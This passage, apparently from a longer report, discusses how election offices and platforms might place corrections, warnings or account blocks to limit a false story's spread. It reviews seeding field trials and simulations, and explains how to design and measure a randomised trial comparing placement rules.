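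This changes which accounts are most valuable. In the running example, suppose a warning halves susceptibility, A's susceptibility is 0.6, B's is 0.9 and the story deceives everyone else it reaches. Warning account A saves 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.375 accounts on average, and warning account B saves 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.45. B is now the better choice, although A has more followers. The value of a warning depends on the account's initial susceptibility as well as its position, whereas the value of a corrective seed depends only on position.

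To avoid slow simulations, Furutani and colleagues approximate the spread using only the most probable path between any two accounts and ignoring paths with a probability below 0.001. Their algorithm took about 20 seconds on small test networks, roughly a hundredth of the greedy algorithm's time. Its results were similar, but it has no formal guarantee.

They then tested it on two networks built from Twitter users who had shared stories checked by PolitiFact and GossipCop, with 30,813 and 75,915 nodes. It reduced the false story's spread more than any alternative, and it favoured accounts that were both gullible and likely to receive the story. On the GossipCop network, accounts chosen by a method for placing corrections were barely better warning targets than those chosen by simple rules. A corrector therefore shouldn't reuse a list of corrective seeds to decide whom to warn.

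The inputs to this test were weak. Furutani and colleagues estimated susceptibility as (false stories shared + 1)/(stories shared + 2). Most users had shared only one story, so their susceptibility was either 2/3 or 1/3. They assumed an average warning effect of 0.5. The networks had barely more links than nodes, so a false story had few alternative routes, and protecting a single account probably looked more effective than it would be on a denser network. However, replacing each account's warning effect with the average made almost no difference, so a corrector may not need to know how well the warning works on each person.

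The strongest assumption is that everyone who sees through the story shares a correction. Many people would just scroll past. If they do, warnings no longer have diminishing returns, and the same is true of corrections that don't spread. Furutani and colleagues show that if warnings work perfectly and nobody passes corrections on, their problem becomes the same as removing accounts from the network.

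Warnings can also make people doubt true information. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims but also made factual ones less credible. If an election office warns everyone about false polling hours and then extends the real ones because of a storm, some voters may not believe the announcement. The placement objective counts only saved accounts, so it doesn't measure this harm.

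### Limiting accounts instead

A platform can also stop a story by blocking accounts. Computer scientists call this influence minimization. The task is to remove up to k accounts, other than the rival seeds, so that the false story reaches as few of the remaining accounts as possible. *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard and hard to approximate closely.

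They did find a fast way to score candidates. In any one live-edge graph, blocking an account saves that account and every account the story could reach only through it. A dominator tree places each account below the last account that every route to it must cross. The number of accounts saved is the size of the branch that starts at the blocked account, so they can score every candidate from one tree. In the running example, if the links from R to A, from A to C and from B to F are live, A's branch contains A and C, so blocking A saves two accounts.

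Because blocking lacks diminishing returns, Xie and colleagues don't rely on the greedy algorithm alone. They start with the rival seeds' direct followers, since blocking all of them would stop the story, and then try to replace each one with a better choice. *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee through sandwich approximation, the method described earlier for several campaigns at once.

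In simulated cascades on a network of 1.13 million YouTube users, Chen and Wang found that blocking 100 accounts reduced a false story's reach by 44.3%, from about 80,900 users to 45,100, but the algorithm was given the sources and every probability.

In the same model, a correction could do at least as well as blocking if those 100 people agreed to post it before the story reached them. Each of them would then refuse to pass the story on, which has the same effect as removing them from the network, and the correction may spread from them and save more accounts. In the running example, blocking A and seeding A both save 1.25 accounts. However, the platform can block accounts without anyone's consent.

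That also makes it hard to justify. The formal problem removes people who haven't shared the false story because of where they sit in the network, and the objective counts a blocked user as saved if the story would have reached them. The formula also leaves out the user complaints and worries about censorship mentioned earlier, so it treats silencing a local newspaper the same as silencing an abandoned account.

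Milder limits have smaller benefits and smaller drawbacks. If the platform halves the chance that followers see A's posts, it saves 0.375 accounts on average instead of 1.25, because A can still adopt the story and sometimes pass it on. The platform could also make one suspect post harder to share instead of restricting a person. Henry found that each additional click needed to share a false statement substantially reduced sharing. Like a note, an extra click applies wherever the post goes and leaves users free to share it.

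## Testing whether optimised placement is worth it

Every test of computed seeds described so far was a simulation. Researchers have also run field trials in which real people passed messages on. None of the trials below had a rival message, so they show whether choosing seeds carefully helps a message spread, but not whether it helps a correction arrive before a false story.

### Field trials with a single message

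*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2018) describes two trials in India. In 213 villages in Karnataka, the researchers told a few households that anyone who called a certain number would win cash or a phone, then counted the calls. They gave the news to random households in some villages, to respected elders in others, and to "gossips" in the rest, people other villagers had named as good at spreading news. In 521 villages in Haryana, six people per village spread the word about monthly vaccination camps, and the researchers counted the children who came.

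*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in 32 Honduran villages. The researchers gave 5% of villagers vitamins, or chlorine for purifying water, along with tickets that friends could exchange for the same product. They chose these villagers at random, by number of contacts, or by asking random villagers to name a friend. The last method relies on the friendship paradox, which is that a randomly named friend tends to have more friends than a randomly chosen person. This happens because popular people are on many others' lists of friends.

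| Trial and outcome | Random seeds | Popular or respected seeds | Nominated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka, calls per village | 8.1 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Haryana, children per vaccination camp | 18.1 | Not tested | 23 |
| Honduras, vitamin tickets redeemed | 66.2% | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| Honduras, chlorine tickets redeemed | 55.6% | 55.9% | 54.5% |

Nominated seeds did best in three of the four comparisons, and popular or respected people never clearly beat randomly chosen ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people tend to know each other, so their audiences overlap. Purifying water with chlorine required a change of habit, which may take encouragement from several friends.

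The vitamin result is stronger for direct contacts than for longer chains. After adjusting for differences between villages, seeds' friends redeemed their tickets at a 65% higher rate when the seeds were nominated. For the tickets those friends passed on, the difference was only 15% and could be due to chance.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a larger trial that did find effects on friends of friends. The trial gave households in 176 Honduran villages 22 months of health education. Choosing nominated friends was more efficient than choosing at random for 34 of 117 outcomes, and on average it reduced the share of households that needed to receive the programme by 7.4 percentage points. After accounting for who had received the visits, the advantage extended to 93 outcomes but shrank to 2.9 points. It was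 largest when the programme reached few households, as is usual for a corrector with a small budget.

Nominations may also capture qualities that a map of the network leaves out. Banerjee and colleagues found that nominees were usually central in their networks, but that centrality explained only part of their success. Villagers may also have considered who was talkative or persuasive. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) warn in an earlier version of the paper that nomination may not work in networks of millions. They also designed the phone message so that nobody had to trust the person passing it on, whereas a correction usually depends on trust.

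### When spread does not follow the links

*Activating the "Breakfast Club"* (Hu, Wilder and colleagues, 2018) analyses a trial that used algorithms to choose seeds. The trial followed 173 homeless young people in three separate networks, where trained peer leaders talked to others about HIV. Algorithms chose the leaders in two networks, and staff picked the most popular people in the third. Three months later, 74% and 72% of the other participants in the first two networks had heard about HIV from a leader, compared with 35% in the third.

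Computed seeds seem to have done much better, but each method was tested on only one network, so differences between the three groups could explain the result.

The message also didn't spread as the cascade model predicted. Of the 52 people who heard it, 17 had no path of recorded friendships to any leader. (The paper's text gives this share as 50%, but its table implies 33%.) People with more links to leaders were no more likely to hear the message. In one network, the model predicted that about 99% of leaders' direct contacts would hear it, but only 71% did.

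Hu and colleagues propose that leaders also approached people outside their own circles. The researchers may have missed some friendships, but Hu and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because surveys tend to record the strongest ties and the isolated participants confirmed that they had talked to a leader.

In one set of simulations, seeds chosen under one model of spread reached over 90% of the largest possible audience under another. Seeds chosen with the wrong model can therefore still be useful for spreading a single message. Relying on the wrong model is riskier for a correction, because the corrector also needs to know which message will reach each account first.

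### Buying more seeds instead of better ones

If careful selection brings only a small gain, a corrector could spend the money on more seeds. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) show in *Just a Few Seeds More* that in many networks, either choosing seeds at random and adding a few extra spreads a message further than choosing the optimal seeds, or even the optimal seeds don't spread it far. Their result is for a single message in the independent cascade model.

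Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) explain the reason in an earlier draft. If a hub is linked to thousands of people and a message crosses each link with probability 0.5, a seed at the hub reaches about half of them. A message seeded with one random person among them reaches the hub only half the time, but one seeded with five reaches it with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Popular accounts are easy to reach because they have so many contacts.

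In simulated random networks of 1,000 people, where each person passed the message to 1.5 others on average, seven random seeds came within 5% of the reach of the five best seeds. The comparison favoured the five best seeds, because the algorithm that chose them knew in advance who would tell whom. The draft also cites an estimate that surveying 120 Indian villages to map their networks would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

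Banerjee and colleagues object that the result requires plenty of time, many seeds and a message that people accept from a single contact. They argue that their villages did not meet these conditions. Some simulations support them. With only one or two steps before the deadline, random seeding in Indian village networks needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match optimised placement. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) considers behaviour that people adopt only after several friends have. For such behaviour, random seeds achieved about 50% of the optimal spread, and a rule based on network structure achieved about 80%.

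The 2018 draft also warns that the result does not extend to stopping fake news, which it compares to vaccination. If a false story starts with one of the hub's contacts, vaccinating the hub stops it, while vaccinating five random contacts hardly helps. However, this comparison assumes that vaccinated people pass nothing on.

Random seeds can work well if they spread a correction instead. Suppose both messages start together and the correction wins ties. Five random contacts then have a 97% chance of getting the correction to the hub in time, which protects everyone who would have heard the false story through the hub. But if the correction starts one step late, the false story reaches the hub first and the five seeds protect almost nobody. A correction seeded at the hub would still be in time. Chosen seeds are therefore much more valuable when the correction is slightly late, at least in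 this network.

Random seeds also do poorly when much of the network is not at risk. In the fourteen-account example, with no delay, it takes six random seeds to save more accounts than one seed at A. But a random choice between R's two followers, A and B, saves 1.125 accounts on average, 90% of what A saves. Most of the benefit comes from knowing where the story started, and the optimisation adds little. A trial should test these two advantages separately.

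### Using too many seeds

In *Engineering social contagions*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2013) simulated the spread of a mobile service using records of 27 million Yahoo users. They found that seeding more than 0.2% of the users was wasteful, because the additional people would have brought in more adopters if left to join on their own. Similarly, an election office would gain little by recruiting people who were about to post the correction anyway.

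Too many seeds can even reduce long-term adoption. In *When Can Overambitious Seeding Cost You?*, Iyer and Adamic simulate products that people use to communicate with friends. If a company gives a messaging app to everyone at once but few people use it at first, many find nobody to talk to and abandon it for good. In the simulations, waiting to offer people the app until some of their friends used it regularly could lead to more lasting use.

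This study also had no rival message, and a correction can be useful to someone whose friends aren't using it. The result applies better to a volunteer correction group, whose members may leave if they join before there is enough activity. For corrections themselves, the more relevant danger is the one described earlier, that an extra correction can displace a more trusted one.

### Choosing the rules to compare

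A corrector who wants to know whether computed placement is worthwhile could prepare a trial as follows:

1. List several plausible versions of the network, the propagation probabilities and the rival seed set, including links that a recommendation feed might create.
2. Compute the best seeds for each version.
3. Make a shortlist of the accounts that appear repeatedly, and of any that do reasonably well throughout.
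4. Score combinations of these accounts across all the versions, and pick the combination with the best average or the best worst case.
5. Compare it with simpler rules that cost the same in total.

Recurrence alone is not enough to choose the seeds. The best seed is different in each of four versions of the running example, all with no delay. It is A in the original, B if R reaches A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.9, one of H's followers if H started the story, and H if H adopts R's story from the feed with probability 0.5. Across the four versions, B saves the most accounts on average, 0.95 compared with 0.81 for A.

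The simpler rules should include sending corrections to random accounts, sending them to the accounts with the most followers, and attaching notes to copies of the false story. A fourth rule, sending corrections to random followers of accounts that have shared the story, uses information about where the story has spread but doesn't optimise placement.

A corrector without a full map of the network could also test methods that need less data. In *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, Sadler (2025) sorts people into broad categories, estimates how many others an average seed in each category would reach, and seeds the best category. Using this for corrections would require counting the accounts saved from the disinformation instead of the accounts reached. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) describes algorithms that use a limited number of queries about who is connected to whom. Neither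 method includes a rival message, and both were tested in simulations.

### A cost comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an election office can spend $5,000 on each false story, and each story would mislead 3,000 accounts without a correction. Software that computes seeds costs $60,000, or $3,000 per story if the office uses it for 20 stories as expected. The accounts it selects cost more to recruit than random ones because the office must persuade particular people. Every number in this example is invented, including the results.

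| Rule | Preparation | Cost of each seed or note | Number the office can afford | Accounts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed seeds | $3,000 | $50 | 40 | 600 |
| Random followers of accounts that shared the story | $500 | $25 | 180 | 540 |
| Notes on copies of the story | $0 | $200 | 25 | 450 |
| Accounts with the most followers | $0 | $100 | 50 | 250 |
| Random accounts | $0 | $20 | 250 | 200 |

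Computed seeds save far more accounts than random ones. Even if every additional random seed saved as many accounts as the first 250 did on average, matching the computed seeds would take 750 random seeds and cost $15,000. The advantage over random followers of sharers is much smaller and depends on how often the office uses the software. With 19 stories instead of 20, the office could afford only 36 computed seeds per story, which would save 540 accounts at 15 each, the same as the random followers. With fewer than 19 stories, the random followers would save more.

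If the office needs an extra day to compute the seeds and reach the chosen people, the trial should start the corrections placed with them a day later than the others. Otherwise it would test a faster service than the office can provide.

### Randomising communities or stories

A trial cannot simply assign individual users to receive a correction or not, because corrections spread between users. Suppose 10% of users share a false story without a correction and 6% share it with one. If users in the comparison group see enough of their friends' corrections to get half the benefit, 8% of them will share the story. The trial will then measure a reduction of two percentage points instead of the true four.

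A test of placement rules has to compare whole networks rather than individual people, because each rule chooses a set of seeds for a whole network. Each network therefore provides one result, however many people it contains. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) criticises earlier field studies that neither chose seeds at random nor randomly assigned different rules to different villages. Without at least one of these, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the seeds from other differences between villages.

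A platform could randomly assign different placement rules to communities with few links between them, such as distant towns or language groups, and compare the results when the same false story reaches all of them. Some corrections will still spread between communities. The platform can reduce this problem by excluding accounts with many contacts in other communities from both the seeds and the results.

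If stories spread across the whole platform, each new story can be randomly assigned one placement rule. Every story can still get an attached note, so the assignment affects only which seeds are added. The platform should keep the assignments secret from the rival, who could otherwise save its best stories for the weakest rule.

Randomising stories requires a lot of them, because some spread far more than others. A standard formula for the number of stories needed per rule is

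**16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²,**

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that, after adjusting for how fast each story was spreading before the correction, the standard deviation is half the average number of accounts misled. In the invented example, computed seeds reduce that number from 3,000 to 2,400, or by 20%. Detecting this against no seeding at all would take 16 × (0.5 ÷ 0.2)² = 100 stories per rule.

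Comparing computed seeds with random followers is far harder. Computed seeds leave 2,400 accounts misled and random followers leave 2,460, a difference of only 2.4%, which would take more than 6,000 stories per rule to detect. The office's 20 stories are too few for either comparison, so it would have to pool results with other offices or rely on a platform. Randomising many communities within each story would help, because differences between stories would then affect every rule alike.

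### What to measure and when to stop

The trial could measure exposure to the false story, sharing or belief.

- Exposure records show who saw the false story and whether the correction reached them first. They reveal whether the placement worked as planned, but seeing a story doesn't mean believing it.
- Sharing is closest to what the cascade model counts, and platforms can measure it without asking anyone. But it misses people who believe the story and keep quiet.
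- Belief matters most to an election office. Measuring it requires a survey of people across the whole community, including those who never saw the correction. The survey can ask when polls close without repeating the false claim.

Most trials could sensibly use the number of accounts that share the false story as the main outcome and add a smaller survey of belief. The researchers should choose the main outcome before they start, because if they tested 117 outcomes at the 5% level and the correction affected none of them, about six would still look significant by chance. The survey should also measure belief in true information, in case corrections make people doubt it.

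Testing many rules creates a similar problem, because the rule with the best result probably did well partly by luck. *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (2021) describes a vaccination trial in 915 villages that tested 75 combinations of policies, including random and nominated seeds. It adjusts the estimate for the best combination to allow for this "winner's curse". A corrector could instead test a few rules and repeat the trial with the apparent winner.

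Before the trial, the corrector should also decide what result would end computed placement. A reasonable criterion is to stop if, after the planned number of stories, computed seeds have not clearly done better than the best simple rule at the same cost. Computed seeds need more personal data and upkeep, so an inconclusive result would also favour the simple rule. The corrector should stop earlier if the seeds increase sharing of the false story or make people doubt correct voting information.

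### Who has the data

Only the platform has full records of who saw each post without sharing it, when they saw it and how the feed ranked it. It may also have records of deleted posts and suspended accounts. Without this data, a researcher can't tell whether a correction arrived too late or failed to persuade people. Platforms can also run experiments themselves, as X did when it hid notes from some users.

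Outside researchers have less access. X publishes its Community Notes data, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected messages from public Telegram channels. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, including those to elections. They can analyse these data, but the Act doesn't let them change what users see.

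A company can also choose to share data. Yahoo made available, through its research programme, the records that Aral and colleagues used, although the researchers could not legally share them. Those records cover instant messages and a mobile service from 2007, so they contain neither a false story nor a correction competing with it.

Researchers without a platform's help can still run part of the trial. They can recruit volunteers in randomly chosen towns, ask them to post a correction when a false story appears, and survey residents about what they believe. They could use nominated seeds, which require no map of the network, in some towns and compare them with random volunteers. However, they would not know how many residents had seen the false story first.
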